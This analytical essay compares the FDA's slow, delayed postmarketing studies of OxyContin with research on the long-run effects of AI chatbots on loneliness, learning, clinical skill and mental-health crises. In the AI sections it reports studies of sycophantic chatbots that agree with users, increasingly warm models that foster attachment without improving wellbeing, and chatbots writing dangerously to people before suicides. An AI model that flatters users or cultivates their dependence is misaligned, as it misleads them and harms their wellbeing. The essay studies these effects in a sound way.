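Prescribing and distress can both cause the same death, so attributing half of the deaths to prescribing doesn't limit distress to the other half. Someone who dies after losing a job and being offered a friend's oxycodone might have survived if either hadn't happened. Alpert and colleagues accept that economic and cultural factors may have contributed a meaningful share. They estimate that OxyContin explains about a third of the rise in deaths from all causes since 1998 among white Americans aged 45 to 54, the group Case and Deaton were most worried about, so most of that rise must have other explanations. They don't count any benefit from better pain relief, so their estimate is of OxyContin's harm, not its overall effect.

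### Whether anyone could have known sooner

The early increase in deaths was small. Alpert and colleagues estimate that in 1997 OxyContin added 0.28 deaths per 100,000 people in the more exposed states, or about 14 deaths in a state of five million. By 2002 it added 2.20 per 100,000, or about 110 deaths in a state of that size. People who die from addiction usually die years after it begins. One study of people who injected drugs found a median of 7.7 years between their first injection and death.

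Even with complete records and two decades of hindsight, the estimates for single years don't become statistically significant until after 2001. Pooling 1996 to 2000 gives a significant result, but nobody could have done that before the 2000 death data were ready. Death statistics alone would probably not have established the harm much before 2001 or 2002, when several states and the FDA were already responding to cruder signals. The longer delay came afterwards, when prescribing grew for another decade despite the warnings.

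A slow harm from AI could be just as hard to detect, partly because death certificates have no code for chatbots. An employer may see a worker who can no longer write a report without AI as proof of how useful AI is. Some of the harm could fall on people who don't use AI, such as the children of a heavy user.

AI companies have an advantage over coroners because they can store conversations and search them for signs of trouble within days. But having the records doesn't guarantee that a company will check them for harm, as Purdue's slow use of its prescribing data showed.

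Researchers could estimate OxyContin's effect on deaths largely because five states happened to require cumbersome prescription forms in 1996, which let them compare those states with the rest. If a chatbot becomes available in every state on the same day, researchers will have no such comparison group.

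## What happened when studies and restrictions came after mass use

According to Pink Sheet's *Long-Term Commitments*, Congress took more than thirty years to agree to Senator Edward Kennedy's proposal to let the FDA order studies of drugs already on sale. The president signed the law on 27 September 2007, and the FDA used the new power four times in April 2008. The agency did not use it to order studies of the long-term risks of opioids until September 2013, a year after US opioid prescribing had peaked.

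During the last part of that wait, the FDA held a scientific workshop in May 2012 and then reviewed published research, which showed how little was known. In July 2012 Public Citizen and a group of doctors sought quicker action. They asked the agency to limit the labels of all opioid painkillers, when used for non-cancer pain, to severe pain, a daily dose equivalent to at most 100 mg of morphine, and at most 90 days of use. The usual approval trial had lasted about 90 days, so this time limit would have brought the labels into line with the evidence. The FDA instead ordered stronger warnings and more research. In 2025 Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, in *Testimony before the joint FDA Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee*, complained that the FDA had still not fully answered the petition.

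The 2007 law also lets the FDA order a study only to assess a known serious risk, a sign of one, or a risk that existing data suggest. That list doesn't include whether a drug still works after a year. This is probably why the agency worded its order for a long-term trial as a study of hyperalgesia (heightened sensitivity to pain) and added that the companies should assess "risk relative to efficacy".

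### From five requirements to eleven

The 2013 order went to every company with an approved extended-release opioid. Its five postmarketing requirements were the trial and four observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to patients without choosing their treatment. The companies formed a consortium to do the work.

They soon found that they lacked the tools to measure the outcomes. There was no generally accepted questionnaire for asking pain patients about misuse. The diagnostic criteria for opioid use disorder dated from a time when most harmful opioid use was illegal, and nobody had tested the standard interviews on people taking opioids prescribed for pain. In February 2016, when OxyContin had been on sale for twenty years, the FDA replaced the five requirements with eleven. Two were the main studies (3033-1 and 3033-2), one was the trial, and the other eight were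 for developing and checking ways to measure the outcomes.

Four of those eight studies tested whether computer rules could use insurance and medical records to identify patients who were addicted or who collected prescriptions from several doctors. None of the rules worked well enough to use. This finding was useful because much of the earlier research had relied on such records. Study 3033-1 later showed that records can miss addiction. It excluded anyone with a recorded diagnosis of opioid use disorder, but interviews found that 63 of the patients it enrolled already had the disorder.

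### Addiction and overdose in the two main studies

The original plan for 3033-1 was to follow people who had just started an extended-release opioid. In 2017 the companies told the FDA that recruiting these patients would take until 2028. Doctors were writing fewer new prescriptions for these drugs, and an unexpectedly large share of the patients who got them were terminally ill. The FDA extended the deadline by a year and let the companies add a second group of patients starting long-term therapy with any of the more tightly controlled opioids.

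Investigators at ten sites invited 9,601 people and enrolled 2,388 between 2017 and 2021. They questioned each patient at the start and every three months for a year. A separate survey covered people who had already taken opioids for at least a year. Misuse here means taking the drug for a medical purpose but not as directed, such as taking an extra pill on a bad day. Abuse means taking it for its psychological or physical effects, such as a high.

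| Outcome | New extended-release patients, within 12 months | New long-term patients, within 12 months | Patients treated for a year or more, when surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 22.8% | 21.6% | 14.6% |
| Abuse | 9.4% | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| Moderate-to-severe opioid use disorder, standard criteria | 5.8% | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| The same, counting most symptoms only if the patient took opioids for reasons other than pain | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.7% |

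The two sets of criteria account for most of the spread in the addiction figures. The standard criteria can wrongly classify patients as addicted because they spend hours getting a legitimate prescription filled or can't cut down without the pain returning, while the narrower criteria can miss people who are both addicted and in pain. The first two columns leave out anyone who had the problem at the start. Patients also had a reason not to admit to an interviewer that they took their pills to get high. Since the study had no comparison group of pain patients who weren't taking opioids, it can't show how much of the harm the drugs caused.

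Study 3033-2 was much bigger and used existing records of 220,249 people who began long-term opioid therapy between 2006 and 2016. They were covered by one of two commercial insurers, a managed-care plan or a Medicaid programme. Within five years, about 1.5% of the commercial and managed-care patients and 4.1% of the Medicaid patients had an opioid overdose. About one overdose in six was fatal. Patients who started on higher doses were at higher risk.

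These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that patients who left the study were as likely to overdose as those who stayed. Only 37,051 patients, 17% of the original group, were still under observation after five years. To get a five-year figure, the researchers calculated the chance of getting through each period without an overdose, using only the patients still under observation, and multiplied those chances together. If a patient became addicted, lost a job and the insurance that came with it, and overdosed a month later, the study would record someone who left without an overdose. The FDA (2025) acknowledges that losing about 80% of patients may have biased the estimates, and that the entry rules may have selected people at lower risk.

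The study excluded anyone who had overdosed in the previous nine months. It also required 70 days' supply of opioids within 90 days, so it missed anyone who died in the second month of treatment. The overdose rate was highest in the first three months after patients qualified. One explanation the FDA offers is that the most vulnerable patients overdose early, so those who remain are less vulnerable. Abrams warned against concluding from this that the danger soon passes, and the labels now state that serious risks persist throughout treatment.

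By the time the FDA's advisers discussed the results in May 2025, the data were old. About 69% of the patients in 3033-2 had started long-term therapy before 2013, and so before the FDA ordered the study. Since then, doctors had cut back on prescribing and fentanyl had transformed the illegal market. The companies had finished the study in June 2021, but the FDA kept finding omissions and errors in their reports, and each correction could take months because several sites were involved.

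Some of the delay occurred because the researchers had to check that their method of finding overdoses in records worked. But insurers had most of the patients' early records throughout, and a rougher estimate from the same files could probably have been ready years earlier, while prescribing was still near its peak.

In July 2025 the FDA told companies to put the new figures on the labels of opioid painkillers. It also told them to delete the open-ended phrase "extended treatment period", which had appeared in the agency's own April 2023 revision of the extended-release labels.

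Abrams's view that the two studies revealed little new is a little harsh. A review of research up to 2013 had found addiction rates among chronic pain patients from 0.7% to 23% in its better studies, and 3033-1 narrowed that range considerably for one kind of patient. But Abrams is right that neither study weighed the risks against the benefits, which the trial was meant to do.

### A trial that enrolled 29 patients

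The FDA had asked for a trial of at least a year. Around 2016, the companies began a 26-week trial in patients taking the equivalent of at least 120 mg of morphine a day. They stopped it around 2018, after enrolling 29 people. The FDA said prescribing practices had changed and medical centres weren't interested in taking part. Potential patients feared withdrawal, having to stop their opioids, and being unable to get them back when the trial ended.

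The companies then proposed several other designs. In February 2018 they suggested a year-long comparison of an extended-release opioid with placebo, in which the placebo group could take short-acting opioids when needed. The FDA worried that the patients who lasted a year on placebo would differ from those who lasted a year on the drug. In 2019 the companies proposed an open-label comparison of extended-release and short-acting opioids, and in 2020 they returned to a placebo design, this time allowing up to 40 mg of morphine a day for extra pain relief. The FDA objected that in both designs the control group would also be taking opioids, so the two groups' treatment might not differ enough.

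By 2021 the agency had come to favour an enriched-enrolment trial, and in April 2023 it presented a draft to its advisers. Patients would knowingly take extended-release morphine for about 42 weeks. The investigators would then randomise 400 of those who had done well, half to continue and half to switch gradually to placebo, and follow them for ten weeks.

Patients would take part for about a year, but the randomised comparison would last ten weeks, two fewer than in a typical approval trial. Patients switching to placebo might spend up to eight of those weeks coming off morphine. The trial could usefully show whether people who had done well for ten months got worse when they stopped, but not whether starting had helped them. The FDA presented the design as a compromise that would limit dropouts.

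In July 2025, nearly twelve years after the original order, the FDA still said the trial "will address" the long-term risks and benefits of opioids.

### Why a control group was hard to find

The 29-patient trial needed people on high doses, and by 2016 there were many. But someone who has organised their life around a daily dose of morphine has a lot to lose by agreeing to random assignment. Withdrawal also makes placebo comparisons hard to interpret.

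Studying people who have never taken opioids avoids both problems, but mass prescribing had made such people harder to find among patients with severe chronic pain. The draft discussed in 2023 instead called for people who had already taken short-acting opioids for at least three months and were unhappy with the results. Then, as prescribing fell, new long-term patients also became scarce, which nearly stalled 3033-1. Researchers studying how chatbots affect students may have similar trouble once nearly every student uses one.

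The SPACE trial avoided these obstacles by enrolling no existing long-term patients and having no placebo group. The FDA considered a similar design but worried that patients willing to join might have milder pain, and that a trial comparing two active treatments would need far more people. Both concerns are reasonable, but SPACE produced an answer in 2018, and the ordered trial had produced none by 2025.

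### Training that doctors could ignore

The FDA's other main response was the risk evaluation and mitigation strategy of July 2012, but doctors didn't have to take the free courses that companies offered under it. Until 2018 the programme covered only extended-release products, a small minority of opioid prescriptions. The FDA then extended it to the short-acting opioids that patients take at home, and broadened the course material to cover pain management in general and to address nurses and pharmacists too. Since March 2025, companies have had to give pharmacies prepaid envelopes on request, so that patients can post back leftover pills.

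It is unclear whether any of this reduced harm. James Heyward and colleagues reported in 2020 that, after five years, neither the FDA nor the companies could say whether the original programme had cut inappropriate prescribing or improved patients' health. Opioid prescribing did fall from 2012, but states, insurers and hospitals introduced their own restrictions over the same years. Doctors who volunteer for a course on safe prescribing may also have been more careful to begin with, so comparing them with other doctors can overstate the course's effect. The FDA could have learned more by introducing the training in some regions before others.

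### Overdue studies of other drugs

Opioids were an unusually hard case, but late studies are common. In *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (2026), David Hilzenrath of KFF Health News describes Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. FDA experts argued against approving it, partly because the company had supplied limited safety data. The agency approved it anyway in 2021 and ordered a long study of side effects, including liver damage. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused. In April 2026 the agency published a proposal to withdraw the approval. Hilzenrath also found in FDA data that hundreds of follow-up studies of drugs and devices were behind schedule.

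Estimates of how often companies delay or never start studies of approved drugs vary with what people count. *Many Drug Companies Fail to Conduct Timely Safety Checks on Medicines* (Emery, 2017) reports that Steven Woloshin and colleagues found companies had never started 20% of 614 studies dating from 2009 and 2010. FDA officials replied that this analysis mixed required studies with ones that companies had only promised, and ignored justifiable delays. By their count, RAPS reports, 88% of required studies were on schedule in 2015. The two figures don't really conflict, because a study can be on schedule and still be years from a result. In fiscal 2020, 29% of nearly 1,200 open requirements for conventional drugs had missed a milestone, according to CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed*.

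Most companies do seem to finish their follow-up research eventually, and RAPS describes a study in which they had done so for nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined. The results are often useful. Undark's *Approve First, Ask Questions Later* cites a government inspector's finding that nearly all the required studies completed in 2014 led the FDA to request a change to the drug's label. Until a study is done, doctors and patients rely on a label that may be wrong. Lyrica, a non-opioid drug for nerve pain, went on sale with a study of its effects on eyesight due in 2009, but it was still listed as delayed in 2018.

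The FDA has seldom forced companies to finish follow-up studies on time. Industry advisers told Undark in 2018 that the agency had never fined a company or made one withdraw a drug for failing to do such a study. Herder, a researcher who spoke to FDA officials about the problem, told RAPS that they were well aware of it and still fiercely defended relying on these studies. Herder argues that the agency has no legal power to withdraw an approval because a required study is missing, and that companies probably comply because they hope to win approval for further uses of the same drug. If so, opioid makers must have had little incentive to comply, because their products were already approved for a very broad indication.

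The 2007 powers may also have done less overall than Congress hoped. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a review of 560 drugs that found no overall change in the time from approval to the FDA's first safety action, although some kinds of action came sooner.

### The harder-to-crush tablet

Some of the corrections to opioid prescribing also caused harm. In August 2010, Purdue introduced a harder-to-crush OxyContin in the United States to deter people from snorting or injecting the drug. The new tablet did not prevent people from swallowing too many. It also removed a familiar supply for people who were already addicted and accustomed to injecting, without treating their addiction.

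Many people who had misused OxyContin turned to heroin after the tablet was changed in 2010. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula (2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. Misuse fell most where it had been highest, and heroin deaths rose most in the same states. Alpert and her colleagues attributed up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths after 2010 to the new tablet. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the change, especially in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easy to get. They estimated that each prescription opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

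The month-by-month timing and the differences between states make a coincidence unlikely. The size of the effect is less certain, because heroin was becoming easier to get in some places anyway. The comparison of triplicate states with the rest of the country found no statistically significant difference in heroin deaths after 2010. The FDA's account of these years describes the move from prescription opioids to heroin and then fentanyl but does not attribute it to the new tablet.

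Both studies also measure what happened to a population in which many people were already addicted. If a harder-to-crush tablet had been introduced in 1996, it might have kept some people from ever starting to inject, and far fewer addicted users would have been pushed towards heroin. But there is little evidence that such tablets make long-term therapy safer. Abrams notes that they were generally not linked to lower rates of addiction or overdose in the studies the FDA ordered. Only about a tenth of the extended-release patients in 3033-1 had taken one, so that study could have missed a modest benefit.

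### Patients whose doses fell too fast

In 2016 the CDC advised doctors to avoid raising doses for chronic pain to the equivalent of 90 mg of morphine a day or more, or to carefully justify doing so. This was sensible advice about increasing a dose, but some doctors, insurers and state programmes treated the number as a ceiling for everyone, including patients who had been taking more than that for years. Some doctors cut doses quickly or stopped prescribing without the patient's agreement. Others dismissed these patients, who then couldn't find anyone else to treat them. According to the FDA, some people applied the limits to medicines that treat opioid addiction.

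When a patient whose body has adapted to a high dose has it cut suddenly, withdrawal sets in and pain can become much worse. Tolerance also fades, so a patient who later goes back to the old dose, or buys pills of unknown strength, is more likely to overdose. In 2019 the FDA warned that abrupt cuts had led to severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide, and it added instructions on gradual reduction to the labels. "No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing", published that year by the team that wrote the CDC guideline, criticized the way people were applying it. The CDC's 2022 revision dropped the 90 mg threshold from its main recommendations and advised against stopping suddenly unless the patient was in immediate danger. The FDA's 2025 label changes repeated the warning about rapid reductions.

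Alicia Agnoli and colleagues (2021) tried to measure the danger of reducing doses, using records of about 114,000 patients on stable, fairly high opioid doses. After a reduction began, patients had 9.3 episodes of overdose or withdrawal per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 in periods without one. Mental health crises were more than twice as frequent. Some of this gap may exist because doctors reduce doses for patients who are already in trouble, but it is large enough to suggest that a rapid cut is itself a risky treatment.

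The FDA acknowledges that the studies it ordered in 2013 did not examine how changing or stopping a dose affects the risk of overdose, suicide or a move to illegal drugs. The agency and the drug companies designed them when the main worry was how many patients would become addicted or overdose while taking opioids. By the time the results reached the agency's advisers, millions of patients had already had their prescriptions reduced or stopped.

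## What has been measured about the long-run effects of AI use

The public has had ChatGPT for four years. Researchers have followed some chatbot users for about a year, but those users chose how much they used AI. The main trials that randomly assigned people to different kinds or amounts of use, and then measured their wellbeing, lasted two to six weeks, compared with twelve weeks for a typical opioid approval trial.

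Two surveys account for most of the year-long evidence. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and followed up with them about twelve months later.

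The best-known trial is by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford University ran one twice as large (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested chatbots that flatter their users (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid people to stop using AI (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app designed to improve students' wellbeing.

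| Study | Participants | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 adults in four countries | 12 months | The same people at other times | More social chatbot use predicted more loneliness on one measure but not on a broader one |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 at follow-up | About 12 months | Lighter users | Sustained heavy use went with lower wellbeing |
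| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Students at several institutions | 6 weeks | A control group | Better mood and a faster fall in loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same model, plus 1,506 people who had one conversation | Warmer models raised attachment but not wellbeing |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Other chatbot versions and topics | Small differences between versions; heavier users were lonelier |
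| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | 3 weeks | A neutral chatbot, a challenging one, or no AI | The flattering chatbot lowered satisfaction with real social contact, compared with the neutral one |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users | 2 weeks, and a survey 2 weeks later | One day without AI | People who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely |

### Loneliness and emotional reliance

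Fang and colleagues asked each participant to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one makes people more or less lonely. By the end of the month, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

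In the trial, people who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the AI. This often-cited finding isn't a randomised comparison, because participants chose how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but it couldn't adjust for later events, such as a breakup in the second week, that could make someone lonelier and also lead them to spend half an hour a night with the chatbot.

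Most participants also used it very little. The average was just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed over three million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Results averaged over light users are therefore a poor guide to how those few are affected.

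The UK trial came closer to a dose experiment. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of Meta's open model Llama to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern also seen in addiction. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model rather than a cold one, one extra person came to want the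 AI more while liking it less. Among people who also talked about emotional matters, the estimate was one in 11.

This is a measured effect on attitudes, but it falls short of a diagnosis. "Wanting" here means a rating of sadness at the end of a conversation, and most of the increase came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the AI. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies concluded the evidence does not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts unusually strong bonds because companions also invite users to look after them, but this is mostly theory so far.

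The warm models had no discernible effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. Participants who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. They did no worse than people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, which points more to a missed benefit than to harm, though participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

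Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of short conversations. Kirk and colleagues show that these ratings overestimate how much people will like a warm model after a month, because the appeal of warmth fades. Opioid researchers in 1996 had no such direct measurement of a short-term measure failing to predict a long-term outcome. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were steadily warmer. The typical 2025 model was fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment in the trial.

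Flattery also appeals to users. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 55% wanted to keep using the one that agreed with them. In the three-week trial, people assigned a chatbot like this rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with a neutral chatbot, but they didn't spend less time with other people. The main comparison is between two chatbots, so it shows that the flattering one was worse than the neutral one, but not that it was worse than having no chatbot.

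### What happened when people stopped

Zhao and colleagues studied people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Browser software blocked AI sites for fourteen days in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. People in that group also saw others in person more, and some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Time spent working, mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly.

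Two weeks after the trial, the group that had stopped for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. This is the longest-lasting effect in the table's randomised studies, but it is based on the 442 people who answered the last survey. People in that group said they were using AI less than the others, but there was no significant difference in the ChatGPT records that some participants shared.

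Like the enriched-enrolment opioid trials, this one studied people who were already users, so it can't show what happened when they started. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it heavily. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the fourteen-day group finished, compared with 74% of the other group. Withdrawal can't explain the result, though, because it would have made people who stopped feel worse.

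Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while hours of daily use made no difference. This would fit an effect that builds up over months or years, but early adopters may differ from later ones in many other ways.

### The year-long surveys

Folk and Dunn found that when people used chatbots socially more than before, they later reported more emotional isolation, and that when they felt less connected to others, they later used chatbots more. But the first result depends on a single question. On a broader and more stable measure, chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of social connection. The analysis was exploratory, and Folk and Dunn advise against strong conclusions.

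The Character.AI study lost more of its participants, with only 37% answering the second survey. Among the 331 who answered it and still used chatbots, the number who described a relationship involving companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who kept up intense use had lower wellbeing, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this link to their spending less time with others in person.

That explanation is plausible, but the data can't establish it. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time. Someone who lost touch with friends, became unhappy and then turned to a chatbot would give the same answers as someone whose chatbot use had replaced time with friends. Use at the start of the year did not directly predict wellbeing at the end.

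Other research has similar findings and similar weaknesses. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes a study based partly on social media posts. Aledavood, one of the study's researchers, said "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us".

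There is also good evidence of benefit. An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review reports research showing that AI companions can ease loneliness about as much as contact with another person, at least in the short run. In the Flourish trial, loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but significantly faster among students with the app, who also gained in positive mood and resilience. Flourish was built to improve wellbeing, so a general chatbot may not have the same effect. The trial is still evidence against the idea that talking to an AI is harmful in itself.

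### Learning after the AI is gone

A pupil who solves more problems with an AI may have learned more, or may have let the AI do the thinking. Researchers have to test the pupil again without the AI to find out which.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in a study published in 2025. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. All then took an exam without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but those pupils did 17% worse in the exam than the books-only group. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% but made no significant difference to exam scores. A school that looked only at practice scores would have overestimated how much pupils learned from both chatbots.

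*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a smaller effect with fraction problems. In an experiment with 585 people, those who had practised with AI solved 71% of the final problems on their own, compared with 77% for those who had practised without it. People in an earlier experiment also skipped more problems once the AI was gone, but the difference in skipping wasn't statistically significant in this one.

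Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect in programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. They randomly gave some of the programmers access to AI, and those with access knew less about the library when tested. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports a 17% shortfall in comprehension among those who had the AI write their code, while those who used it to ask about concepts scored above 65%. But the programmers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that results like these don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

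A logic-puzzle study is also hard to interpret because participants chose whether to ask for AI help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without AI, while people who hadn't asked solved 3.86. Weaker solvers probably asked for help more often.

Some experiments find no harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that people did no worse after losing access to AI, and that those with less education did modestly better than if they had never had it. The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from a workplace study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which covered about 5,000 customer-support staff whose AI software suggested replies. When the AI went down, staff who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it arrived,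 which suggests they had learned from its suggestions.

How the AI was used probably explains much of the disagreement. The support staff saw good answers but still had to deal with the customer, while a pupil with an ordinary chatbot could copy the solution. Nearly all the randomised studies tested people within minutes or hours of removing the AI, after brief use, so they can't show whether a pupil who relies on AI for a term catches up in a month or falls further behind each year. A ten-week study by Jošt and colleagues (2024) found that students who relied more on AI learned less, but it had only 32 students and didn't assign them different levels of AI use.

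### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Bowel examinations offer a rare chance to study experts at work. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they look. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 but kept doing some examinations without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared unassisted examinations in the three months before the change with those in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had 28 years' experience on average, so they had learned to do examinations long before the software arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study that directly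 tested clinicians' skill after exposure to AI.

A six-point fall in three months would be alarming if AI had caused it, but the study had no comparison centres without AI, so a change in season or in the kind of patient could have produced it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination didn't fall significantly, and advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes these results as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

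The share of women among the patients fell from 62% to 55%, and men have more adenomas, so this change should have raised detection slightly. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several such factors and still found that detection fell.

A Norwegian trial measured doctors' performance in colonoscopy before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is a cruder measure than counting those that found an adenoma.

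| Share of examinations finding a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the gain among less experienced doctors while the AI was on. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the AI caused no lasting improvement or loss.

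This is reassuring, but it doesn't overturn the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of attention could have faded. The less experienced Norwegians also had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the true rate could have fallen to about 23% within the margin of error, a drop nearly as large as the Polish one.

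There is more evidence that the software helps while it is in use. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. A newer analysis by Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, found gains for less experienced doctors. Results in everyday practice are weaker. Zhou's hospital saw no benefit and stopped using the software.

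If the pooled gain and the Polish loss are both accurate, a clinic that used AI in more than about 43% of examinations would find more adenomas overall than if it never used AI. It is unclear whether this would save lives. The American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against the software because the evidence on cancer cases and deaths was too uncertain.

### Severe mental-health crises

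In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in the second.

These figures estimate how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, but they don't measure how many it harmed. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal or psychotic in any given week even if chatbots didn't exist, and telling ChatGPT may have helped some of them. The estimates also come from OpenAI's own automated detection, and the company warned that such conversations are so rare that they are hard to count accurately.

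Case reports can't establish how often AI use causes psychological crises. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, cites a New York Times count of more than 50 crises linked to chatbots within a year. Dividing 50 by ChatGPT's weekly users would give about one case in 16 million people, which is far too low because journalists hear about only a few cases. Doctors who treat someone for psychosis may never ask about chatbots. Even with a complete count, researchers would need to know how often similar people who don't use chatbots have a first crisis. JCOTS finds little scientific evidence of cause and effect across whole populations, and no effective system for reporting incidents.

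Case reports on AI use have one advantage over early reports of opioid deaths, because a chat log can show exactly what the AI wrote to someone in the hours before a suicide. The log can establish that the product behaved dangerously, even if nobody can prove that the person would otherwise have lived.

The wellbeing trials were far too small to rule out rare crises. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Portenoy and Foley's 38 patients, even if none of the 2,028 people in the UK trial had had a crisis, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.15% a month. Among 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people a month.

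### Short tests and long conversations

People who test AI systems before release also have much less time with them than users do. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but by April 2025 it was giving some testers only days with new models. People then use a model for months, often with earlier conversations stored in its memory.

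Longer testing wouldn't help much if the tests consisted of short, unrelated questions. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, write in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) that real questions often differ dramatically from test sets, and that people change how they use a model as they get used to it. They hope that monitoring after release will track users' health, but describe this as a long-term aim.

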